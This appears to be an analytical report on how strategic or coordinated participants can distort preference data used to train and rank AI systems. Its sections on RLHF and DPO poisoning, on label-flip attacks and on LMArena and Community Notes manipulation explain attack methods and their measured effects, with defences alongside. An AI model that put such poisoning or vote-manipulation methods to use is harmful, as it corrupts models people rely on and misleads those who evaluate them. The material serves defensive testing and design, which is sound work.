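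How people are asked also affects their answers. In 1971, psychologists documented an effect in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. A designer who compared a labeler's choices with her ratings could easily mistake this effect for exaggeration.

Comparing what people say they value with how they rate answers is also unreliable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the original PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and then rated 29,347 chatbot replies. The paper first measured these qualities from the text, for instance by counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give significantly more weight to the measure of that quality in their ratings.

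The mismatch largely disappeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu replaced the text measures with other participants' judgments of each model. People who ranked factuality highly did tend to prefer models that others had found factual. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that people misstated their priorities, because the text measures had failed to capture what participants meant by "factuality".

Concrete requests were a better guide to people's ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. A designer who wants to check reports against later behaviour should therefore ask about specific features, such as length, as well as broad values.

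It is difficult to identify an individual who is misreporting, because an auditor needs enough data on that person to reliably tell when a rating is out of character. Participants in PRISM had a median of six conversations, too few to estimate their personal tastes well. Adding personal information improved predictions of their other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared tastes improved them by 1.11 points.

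It is more practical to compare randomly chosen groups. The table shows what I would expect if a scheme averages reports on a scale.

| What the designer changes | Strategic participants | Participants without a settled view | Participants influenced by presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the reports will affect the system | Exaggerate less when they will not | No consistent change | No consistent change |
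| The wording or order of the options | Little change | Unpredictable changes | Change in a consistent direction |
| What participants hear about other people's views | Move away from the result they expect | Change in either direction, or move towards the others | Depends on how the information is presented |

The last comparison needs care, because hearing what others think can change someone's mind. When reports are averaged, persuasion and strategy usually change a person's report in opposite directions. If a participant hears that the others want a more cautious chatbot than she does, persuasion would lead her to ask for more caution and strategy would lead her to ask for less. The comparison would not work under a Borda count, since the cautious members in Kube and Puppe's study moved towards the others for strategic reasons.

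### Running a pilot and using the result

The first comparison in the table can serve as a pilot. The designer tells a random half of the participants that their reports will shape the system and tells the other half, truthfully, that their reports are only for research. If the first half choose the ends of the scale more often, the difference is an estimate of how many people exaggerate because they have a stake. People may take less care when their reports don't count, so the designer should also check whether answers in the research half are more random.

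Detecting a small rate of misreporting takes a large pilot. Suppose 20% of honest reports fall at the ends of the scale, about the share in the campus vote, and exaggeration raises this to 27%. The designer would need about 570 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fifteen people in each half would be enough if exaggeration raised the share to 65%.

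The effect on the system depends heavily on who misreports. In the earlier example, 60 people have an ideal point of 40 and 40 people have an ideal point of 60. The table shows the mean report if some people on each side exaggerate to the end of the scale and the rest are honest. The rates of 7% and 45% are close to those in the campus vote and in De Sinopoli and colleagues' averaging game.

| Majority who exaggerate | Minority who exaggerate | Mean report |
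|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 48.0 |
| 7% | 7% | 47.4 |
| 45% | 45% | 44.4 |
| 7% | 45% | 53.5 |

In the last row, only 22% of people overall exaggerate, about half as many as in the row above, yet the result is further from the honest mean and falls on the minority's side of the scale. A pilot should therefore estimate the rate separately for people who want more and people who want less, and for any subgroup with more experience or a larger stake. The pilot will need a larger sample so that each subgroup has enough people for its own comparison.

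## Testing the scheme against a coordinated minority

A pilot can show how many participants exaggerate on their own. A group that agrees on what to report can do more damage, and most guarantees for strategyproof rules cover only one person acting alone. The closest evidence on what an organised group could achieve comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants.

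A designer can treat these results as a rough upper limit on what a coalition could achieve. Attackers in this research choose their false reports freely and lose nothing if the model gets worse, because they never have to use it. Coalition members do have to use the model they influence. They also control only their own reports, usually know little about other people's, and may not all follow the plan. The limit is rough because each experiment shows what one attack achieved, and a cleverer attack might achieve more.

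### Poisoning a model with thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only write messages and rate replies. The attacker sends messages that lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, then rates the false answers up and the correct ones down. In one test, the false claim was that a made-up word is the name of an African animal.

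The researchers simulated this feedback, mixed it with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, and used the mixture to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then had the model choose between the false statement and a realistic one. The original model chose the false statement about 34% of the time. After training with 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, the model typically chose it 75% to 87% of the time.

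| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Poisoned share | False statement chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 73% |

The extra 8,000 ordinary examples cut the poisoned share by almost three quarters but cut the attack's effect by only about a quarter, from 51 points above the original model to 39. If the model had averaged its feedback, the effect would also have shrunk by almost three quarters. Hillel and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples, not their proportion.

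A likely reason is that the ordinary feedback concerned other subjects, so no honest reports about the imaginary animal contradicted the false ones. By contrast, a group that wanted a chatbot to refer more people to doctors would face opposition from everyone else who rates medical answers. A designer should therefore compare the number of false reports with the number of honest reports on the same subject. There may be very few honest reports on that subject even when the whole dataset is huge.

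The experiment does not show whether 1,000 examples would still be enough among millions. The original tests covered two factual questions, four false headlines and one kind of insecure code, all on one model with one training method. The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the attack also works with direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers cross-checked their results on a second 7B model. They acknowledge that companies may already filter out such feedback.

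Companies would not notice such an attack by watching general test scores. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time, while its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### What one false label does to training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied attackers who reverse the labels on existing comparisons. They analysed a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Each comparison pulls the weights towards the recorded choice, and the pull is stronger when the model gives that choice a low probability. Reversing the label removes this pull and adds one in the opposite direction.

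| Probability the model gives the recorded choice | Pull towards it | Opposite pull after a reversal | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

The total is always 1, so each reversal shifts training by a fixed amount:

β × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

Here β is a fixed training setting, so an attacker can calculate the effect of each reversal in advance and look for a set that adds up to the desired change. In larger neural networks, the shift also depends on the state of the model, which makes this planning harder.

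Suppose 100 participants compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. An attacker wants the model to give both answers equal probability. At that point each comparison would pull with a strength of 0.5, so the honest data would pull towards A with a strength of 35 and towards B with 15. The attacker would have to reverse 20 comparisons to cancel the net pull of 20. With 1,000 comparisons split the same way, the attacker would have to reverse 200.

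Yang and colleagues prove a general minimum. If answers' feature lists have a length of at most 1, then

number of reversals ≥ net pull of the honest data at the attacker's target / (2β)

With β = 1, the minimum in the example is 10, half the true number, because the formula allows for comparisons twice as influential as these. A designer can use this minimum to rule out some attacks, but a group that controls more labels than that may still fail. Finding the smallest set of reversals is computationally hard in general.

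The example shows why label-flipping research overstates the power of a coalition. An attacker in that research can reverse the labels of people who chose A, but a coalition of B supporters can change only its own votes, which already favor B. Its members can gain only by misreporting on other comparisons, as B's supporters did in the Borda example when they ranked A below an answer they liked even less.

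### How many false labels an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses attackers who add new comparisons to an existing dataset. These attackers know everything about the training process and can construct a pair of answers with any difference in features they need. Even so, they may need a lot of data, because the number of poisoned comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset, according to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result.

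This is compatible with the thumbs-up experiment. Nika and colleagues consider attackers who want to dictate the model's overall behaviour and so have to outweigh all the honest data that points elsewhere. Hillel and colleagues' attacker wanted to change only one belief, which the honest data did not mention. A coalition with a narrow goal on a neglected subject is closer to the second case.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest label reversals that would produce a given effect. They started with an existing attack that reverses 5% of the labels to make a model's replies longer, then calculated a smaller set of reversals that should lead to the same reward model. They tested both sets on three language models.

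| Dataset | Comparisons | Increase in reply length, 5% reversed | Reversals saved | Increase in length with fewer reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 25% to 44% | 8% to 13% | 29% to 40% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 55% to 163% | 20% to 30% | 27% to 127% |

The attacker can use fewer false labels because the datasets contain far more comparisons than the models have features. Many different sets of false labels then have the same effect, and the attacker can pick the smallest. On the larger dataset, the attack with fewer false labels was also weaker, so part of the reduction came from giving up some of the effect.

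Kusaka and colleagues prove that giving a reward model more features never reduces the number of preferences an attacker must reverse, as long as training leaves the features unchanged. If training can also change the features, an attacker may need far fewer reversals in the worst case.

The original 5% is the more important number for a designer. An attacker who chose the right 8,000 labels out of 160,800 could more than double the length of one model's replies. The *Aligning to Illusions* experiments showed that random errors have to be much more common to do serious harm. A coalition of paid labelers would need a share somewhere between the two, because its members can choose their answers but the company chooses which comparisons they see.

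### Discarding the most influential comparisons

The size of the fixed shift from each reversal depends on how much the two answers differ, not on which one won, so a developer can calculate how much harm a false label could do without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that discards the K comparisons with the largest potential impact, where K is the most labels the developer thinks an attacker could reverse. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

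Both versions were tested on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of which had reversed labels. The table shows how far the trained model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence (0 means identical).

| Labels the attacker reversed | No trimming | Discard | Reduce weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the largest potential impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
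| Those chosen to reach a specific target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first row is the best case for the defence, because the attacker reversed exactly the labels the developer had decided not to trust. In the second row, where every version also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, discarding comparisons reduced the damage by only 9%.

The defence also removes good data when nobody is attacking. To protect against 48,000 false labels, the developer throws away 48,000 comparisons, most or all of which may be honest. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer loses more good data than necessary. In tests on three datasets, the penalised versions beat standard DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, as may well be the case with a coalition of 1% to 10%, the defence could do more harm than the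 attack.

Trimming has another drawback for a scheme meant to serve people who disagree. It discards the comparisons between the most different answers, and participants' reports on those comparisons may reveal the most about their disagreements.

### Users who coordinate openly

In algorithmic collective action, members of a group coordinate changes to their data to get better treatment from a system they depend on. Fans do this to promote an artist, and delivery drivers do it to raise their pay. It resembles strategic misreporting more than data poisoning does, because the members still have to use the system and want it to keep working.

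The basic theory comes from Hardt and colleagues, who published it in 2023. The group adds a signal to its data, such as an unusual character in job applicants' résumés, and pairs it with the result it wants. It succeeds to the extent that the trained system gives that result whenever the signal appears. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guarantee, which for a system that fits its training data perfectly is

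success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × p × Δ

Here α is the group's share of the data, and p is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly everyone else's data favours a different result when the signal is present. The table shows the guaranteed success when Δ is 0.5.

| Group's share | Signal in 0.1% of other data | Signal in 1% | Signal in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 50.5% | No guarantee |
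| 5% | 99% | 90.5% | No guarantee |
| 10% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 10% |

A small group can therefore be almost sure of success if its signal is rare, but even 10% of users can be sure of very little if the signal is common. The theory covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. The analogy fits the thumbs-up experiment, where the made-up word was an extremely rare signal.

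### Mistakes within the group

This guarantee assumes every member follows the plan exactly. Karan and colleagues tested what happens when some do not, using a classifier trained on 20,000 résumés to predict suitable careers. Members were supposed to insert a certain character every 20 words and label their résumé with the target career. A well-coordinated group that supplied only 0.5% of the résumés succeeded almost 100% of the time. When enough members used the wrong character and the wrong label, the success rate fell below 60%.

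A group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate, even though the smaller group had fewer correct résumés (about 45, compared with about 60). The mistakes must therefore have done some harm beyond wasting members' efforts. Errors in the character alone mattered much less. With at least 0.5% participation, the group still succeeded fairly reliably if its members got the label right.

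A coalition that gives preference reports mainly needs to agree on what to approve, which is easier to explain than where to put a character. An instruction such as "give the cautious answer a thumbs-up" leaves little room for error, but "rank the most popular rival last" is harder to follow when members see different answers and have to guess which is the rival. Designers can make coordination harder by showing participants different comparisons in a random order.

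### When several groups act at once

Real campaigns often involve several groups with different aims. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give the example of a city that uses a classifier to decide how each neighbourhood should adapt to climate change. One residents' association edits its records to get street trees, while another wants cool roofs. For a classifier that fits the data perfectly, their guarantee for one group is

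success ≥ 1 − p × Δ × (non-members / group) − overlap × (rivals / group)

Non-members are people in no group, and the overlap is the largest share of another group's data that carries this group's signal. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the data, with p at 1% and Δ at 0.5. Without rivals, its guaranteed success is 90.5%. If a rival group supplies 4% of the data and the overlap is one half, the guarantee drops to about 51%.

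*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to finite datasets and shows that groups can combine their strength. Four groups with 3% of the data each act like one group with 12% if they want the same result for the same signal. If their signals do not overlap, each has only the strength of its own 3%. If they want different results for the same signal, none is guaranteed to succeed.

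They also calculated guarantees for four groups that together supplied 40% of a simulated dataset. The average guarantee was 97% when groups of similar size wanted the same result, and close to zero when they wanted different ones. The second figure is little comfort to a designer, because one group might still win even though none can be sure of it, and everyone else gets a system trained on data that several groups have distorted.

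Battiloro and colleagues tested the theory by training two kinds of classifier on synthetic data and US Census data, with 60 set-ups for each kind. One kind met the guarantee every time and the other failed twice, although 17 of the 60 guarantees were too weak to rule anything out.

A group can create a new association more easily than it can remove an existing one, because removing one means overcoming the ordinary data that support it. A coalition would therefore probably find it easier to decide how a chatbot handles a new or obscure question than to reverse its behaviour on a familiar one.

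### What privacy-preserving training does

Some developers train models with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the finished model. The usual method caps each training example's contribution and adds random noise to the total. Changing one person's record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small probability of failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

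Differential privacy limits each person's leverage, but the limit weakens quickly for groups. With ε = 1, one person can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For ten people acting together, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which offers little protection.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, measured the effect of privacy on collective action using four datasets: résumés, handwritten digits, colour photographs and bank customers' records. In each case, stronger privacy meant a group had to be larger to achieve near-perfect success. But it also made the firm's model less accurate. They conclude that a firm cannot use privacy to prevent substantial influence by a group without making its model uncompetitive.

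Solanki and colleagues also warn that firms could use privacy as a pretext for weakening legitimate collective action, although they found no evidence of this. A designer therefore needs to decide whether to limit all organised influence or only influence that depends on false reports.

### A test with simulated coalitions

A designer can adapt these methods to test a scheme before launch. The test below takes real, honest reports, such as those from the research half of a pilot, and replaces some with simulated misreports.

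1. Train the scheme on the honest reports several times to measure chance variation, as in the leverage test.
2. Form coalitions of 1%, 5% and 10% from participants who want the same change. In a group of 20 people, use one, two and three members instead.
3. Give each coalition a goal on a subject with many reports, then a goal on a subject with few. Also test a general trait, such as longer replies.
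4. Have the members exaggerate, then rank their strongest rival last, then submit the most effective false reports that an automated search can find. Run the search once with full knowledge of the other reports and once with only what participants could realistically know.
5. Repeat the test with 10% and 40% of members making mistakes, and with a rival coalition of equal size.
6. Enlarge the honest dataset and repeat, first with the same number of false reports and then with the same share.

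The last step shows whether the minority's size or its share of the group matters more in this scheme. If its size stays the same and its success barely falls as its share shrinks, collecting more data will not provide much protection.

The designer should measure the minority's success by how much its members gain on average compared with reporting honestly. A group with 10% of the participants ought to have some influence, so comparing the result with a dataset without them would count their legitimate influence as manipulation. The designer should also record how much everyone else loses and on how many questions the system's behaviour changes.

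The table applies the test to two earlier examples. In the first, 60 people want a value of 40 and 40 people want a value of 60. Coalition members from the minority report 100 instead of 60. In the second, 550 labelers rank the answers A, B, C and 450 rank them B, A, C. Coalition members from the minority move A to last place.

| Coalition | Mean (48 if all are honest) | Median (40 if all are honest) | A's Borda lead over B (100 if all are honest) |
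|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.4 | 40 | 90 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 52 | 40 | 0 |

Under the Borda count, the winner stays the same until the coalition reaches 10%, when A and B tie. A designer who tested only smaller coalitions and recorded only the winner would miss the danger, so the test should also record margins.

Berker and colleagues measure a lie in honest votes, which helps to compare rules. In the first example, it would take 50 extra honest people with an ideal point of 60 to raise the mean to 52, so each of the ten liars has the effect of five honest supporters. Under the Borda count, each liar has the effect of one honest supporter. Lying does not move the median, because the members' honest reports were already above it.

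The test should also reflect how participants choose what to report on. Suppose 10,000 people give ten reports each, spread evenly over 500 subjects. If the developer assigns the subjects, a 1% coalition supplies about 1% of the reports on each. If participants can choose, the coalition can put all 1,000 of its reports on one subject. That subject would have about 198 honest reports, so the coalition would supply 83% of the total. Assigning subjects at random, or capping each person's reports on any one subject, would prevent this.

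### Signs of coordination

The simulated coalitions also give the designer something to test detection methods on. Useful signs include:

- a burst of reports on a narrow subject in a short time;
- near-identical answers to questions on which people with the same general view usually differ;
- many participants ranking the same popular option last;
- more reports at the ends of the scale than in the research half of the pilot;
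- a large change in behaviour when the developer retrains without one cluster of similar reports.

None of these proves that anyone lied. Members of a patients' association may discuss a survey beforehand and submit almost identical answers that are all sincere. A detector can also flag far more honest participants than coordinated ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 participants coordinate, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 160 coalition members and 490 honest people, so about three quarters of its flags are false positives.

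Deleting every flagged report would therefore silence many honest people, especially those in close-knit communities. A safer approach is to retrain the system without each suspicious cluster and investigate only the clusters whose removal changes its behaviour. The developer could then ask a random sample of each cluster's members to judge new comparisons on the same subject. People who hold the view should be able to apply it to cases the group has not discussed, although a well-briefed coalition might also pass this check.

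## Examining systems where anyone can submit views

The coalition test works because the designer knows how many people take part and chooses what to ask them. In an open system, one person can use several accounts. Participants may also choose the questions or add their own options, and either can change the result even when every report is honest.

### How LMArena turns votes into ranks

Arena, formerly LMArena and originally Chatbot Arena, is the best-known public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a score, and ranks them by score. Arena also uses the fit to correct for style, since people tend to favour long or heavily formatted answers. In a separate mode, visitors can choose which two models to compare, but Arena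 leaves those votes out of the public rankings.

Companies have good reason to want a high rank, because it affects which models people use and which developers get funding. Because the fit resembles a Borda count, a model's rank also depends on votes between other models. Suppose each pair of three models has been compared 100 times. A and B split their votes 50–50, A beats C 70 times, and B beats C 74 times, so B ranks first. Six more votes for C over B would put A first, even though none of those votes involves A.

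Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how much such tactics could help a chosen model. They added up to 10,000 votes, or up to ten copies of a model, to a dataset of more than 100,000 real LMArena votes on 55 models. They did not alter the live site.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, slow version | Recalculates the scores for each pair to find the more helpful vote | 20 places |
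| Strategic voting, quick version | Votes for the target if it appears, and otherwise for the worse model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks questions that suit the target and votes honestly | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Adds copies of a model that the target beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Adds the copies, then asks the favourable questions | 45 places |

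Most models moved less than these maximums. Nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. But strategic voting could raise many models by two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

### Honest votes on chosen questions

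In strategic prompting, a model's supporters raise its rank by choosing prompts it handles well and voting honestly on the answers. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, they can write all their prompts in Hungarian, which gives the language far more weight than ordinary users would. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th place with Hungarian prompts and another from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Banning bursts of prompts in one language would not solve the problem, because sorting prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content allowed rises of up to 14 places.

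These figures may overstate what new prompts would achieve. Fleisig and colleagues searched about 40 languages for the one in which each model ranked highest, then added copies of existing votes in that language. They required only 20 votes per language, so a model could rank high in one by chance, and copying those votes would magnify the effect of chance. Models with fewer votes in their best language gained more, as one would expect if chance played a part.

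### Adding models to help another model

Strategic nomination doesn't require false votes either. Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of their comparisons, A beats model C in 80%, and B beats C in 70%. If every pair is compared equally often, the models' average win rates determine their ranking.

| Models on the leaderboard | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
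| A, B, C | 60% | 65% | B |
| A, B, C and one copy of C | 66.7% | 66.7% | Tie |
| A, B, C and two copies of C | 70% | 67.5% | A |

A overtakes B even though people still prefer B's answers. This can also happen without any plan to manipulate the ranking. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one company's family of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement.

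Developers can also submit several versions of their own model and publish the one that scores best. A 2025 paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this gave large companies an advantage. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for. It estimated that the highest score among 50 tests would be inflated by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would then remove the advantage. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

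Eleven points is a small difference in quality, equivalent to winning about 51.6% of comparisons, but it can change a model's rank. In a sample ranking released with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking code, 11 more points would have moved one version of Llama 4 past four other models. The uncertainty ranges of those models overlapped, so their order was already weak evidence of which was better.

The promised label deals with lucky scores, but it does not stop someone from adding copies of C to help A, because C's score can be accurate.

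### Defending a leaderboard

To vote strategically, an attacker has to recognise the target model even though its name is hidden. LMArena filters out answers that reveal a model's name, but an attacker can run an open model and check how likely it was to produce the displayed answer. Fleisig and colleagues identified most of the open models they tried with more than 80% precision. They could compare three OpenAI models only by similarity of wording, and precision for those was 40% to 50%, against 25% for guessing. Prompting and nomination do not require identifying the model behind an answer.

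A larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to its size. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of them would be about 100,000. Its rankings for coding and search are closer in size to the dataset in the experiment. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about 1,000 votes could alter the ranking on a simulated Chatbot Arena that had no bot protection or similar defences. A summary of the paper describes mitigation as feasible and reports that the researchers were working on it with the Chatbot Arena team.

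To counter strategic voting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying accounts, checking for people whose votes always help the same model, and limiting how many pairs someone can view without voting. The limit matters because an attacker wants to skip every pair that does not include the target model.

One proposed defence against nomination gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. At full strength, a win by the model in tenth place counts a tenth as much as one by the leader. The idea comes from voting in the Pacific. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and candidates there have entered to help others. Nauru gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Studies of both countries found that the same tactics were much less effective in Nauru.

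| Strength of the reweighting | Average best rise from nomination | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 places | 15 places |
| 50% | 2.63 places | 10 places |
| 75% | 2.81 places | 8 places |
| 100% | 4.39 places | 12 places |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer the 75% version. It almost halves the largest rise, but the average model can gain slightly more than before. An operator would therefore have to decide whether a few large jumps are worse than many small ones.

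One proposed defense against strategic prompting is to group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking. But if 40 languages had equal weight, a language with 20 of 100,000 votes would decide 2.5% of the result, 125 times its present share. The operator would need to set a minimum size for each group, or base the weights on how people actually use the models.

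### How Community Notes looks for agreement

On the social network X, volunteers can propose a short note that adds context to a misleading post. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows the note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm. The same approach could help a developer find proposed chatbot rules that have support across political camps.

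The algorithm models each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these from the ratings. People who rate notes alike get similar viewpoints, which are positions on a scale centered on zero. When a note's supporters all come from one side, the last term accounts for their support, so the note gets little credit for helpfulness. A note normally needs a helpfulness score above 0.40 to appear.

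With the estimates for raters held fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing the best-fitting line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The note's helpfulness is the line's height at viewpoint zero, minus the overall average and the raters' leniency. The table uses 0.17 for both, their average values on X, and leaves out a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero.

| Raters at viewpoint 0.5 | Raters at viewpoint −0.5 | All who say "helpful" | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
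|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, all say "helpful" | 10, all say "not helpful" | 90% | 0.16 | No |
| 90, all say "helpful" | 10, of whom 8 say "helpful" | 98% | 0.56 | Yes |
| 50, of whom 85% say "helpful" | 50, of whom 85% say "helpful" | 85% | 0.51 | Yes |

A majority of 90% fails in the first row, while 85% is enough in the last row. Adding 1,000 supporters at viewpoint 0.5 to the first row would leave its score at 0.16, so an attacker gains little by opening many accounts that all vote like one side.

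### Faking agreement between opposing sides

An attacker can raise a note's score more by using accounts that appear to disagree. If ten accounts at viewpoint −0.5 rated the note in the first row "helpful", that side's average rating would rise from 0 to 0.5 and the score from 0.16 to 0.41.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, worked out how to create such accounts. Four of them work on Community Notes at X. The attack has two stages:

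1. Each account rates ordinary notes as a person with the desired viewpoint would. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so the attacker can train a small model to predict from a new note's text which side will like it.
2. Once the accounts have rating histories from across the scale, they all support the target note.

In a simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoints spread between −0.4 and 0.4. Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to cross the threshold. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

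| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Using viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Using viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the attacker can place accounts anywhere on the viewpoint scale. It falls to 7.0% if accounts can only hold the viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. Notes close to the threshold were much easier to lift, and so few ratings could not lift any note that the algorithm had scored low enough to mark "not helpful".

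A "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose all the existing raters are near −0.5 and like the note. A new rater at −1 who dislikes it makes the fitted line steeper, which raises the line's value at zero. This is rare, but an operator cannot assume that a negative rating always counts against a note.

The attack would cost only about $30.50 for ten accounts and ten ratings, since X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, which costs about $3 a month. That estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement hardly affects this attack, since the accounts already imitate both sides, but the other two measures make reusing accounts riskier. A note also attracts more ratings once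 it is public, and may disappear again if honest raters dislike it.

### The filter X added

X responded by comparing two scores for each note, one based on all ratings and the other only on ratings from contributors whom X asked to rate notes. If the scores differ too much, X does not show the note. Anyone can still rate any note, but attackers can no longer count on getting their accounts into the group that X asks.

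Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost of lifting a note from about $30 to about $3,000. The $3,000 figure comes from their cost model, not from a test of the deployed filter, and a government or large company could easily afford that amount.

### Suppressing helpful notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated data, so they knew which notes were helpful. The data covered 20,000 notes and 10,750 simulated raters. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in most conditions. Lack of data was probably a large part of the reason, because the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes in a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated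 all 2,000 notes.

They then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When these raters targeted all helpful notes, about 12% of raters were enough to stop every helpful note from appearing. The algorithm normally excludes raters whose ratings match its decisions less than two thirds of the time. Above 12%, the dishonest raters had shifted those decisions so far that the filter no longer excluded them.

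A coordinated group could instead suppress only notes that favoured one side. A group making up 20% of raters blocked all the helpful notes it targeted and barely affected the others. In more polarised populations, a group of 5% could be enough to block 90% of the helpful notes it targeted.

The simulated attackers could recognise every helpful note, which real attackers could not. Their attack also needed far more people than Selvam and colleagues' did, because it aimed to suppress thousands of notes instead of promoting one. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. An attack on that scale would leave traces. In the simulation, the published share of targeted notes fell from around 20% to 1%, although an operator could miss this drop if it misjudged which side each note favoured.

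### Overstating a view to an AI mediator

Some systems ask people to explain their views in writing and use a language model to find common ground. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
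2. One model drafts a set of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks any draft that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote.
5. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner, and the system repeats the process with the critiques included.

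In experiments with groups of up to five people, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. An earlier version of the system predicted how strongly each person would agree with a draft. Tessler and colleagues note that this may reward exaggeration. Using rankings instead avoids this problem, but an overstated opinion can still affect which drafts the model writes.

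The five people who share a medical chatbot have ideal levels of caution of 5, 30, 35, 38 and 42. If the model writes three drafts, one at the average of the stated opinions and the others 5 points to either side, honest opinions put the drafts at 25, 30 and 35, and a majority prefers 35. If the member at 42 writes as though she wanted 100, the drafts move to 36.6, 41.6 and 46.6. The majority then prefers 36.6, which is 1.6 points closer to her ideal. If the average had set the outcome directly, the same exaggeration would have moved it 11.6 points closer.

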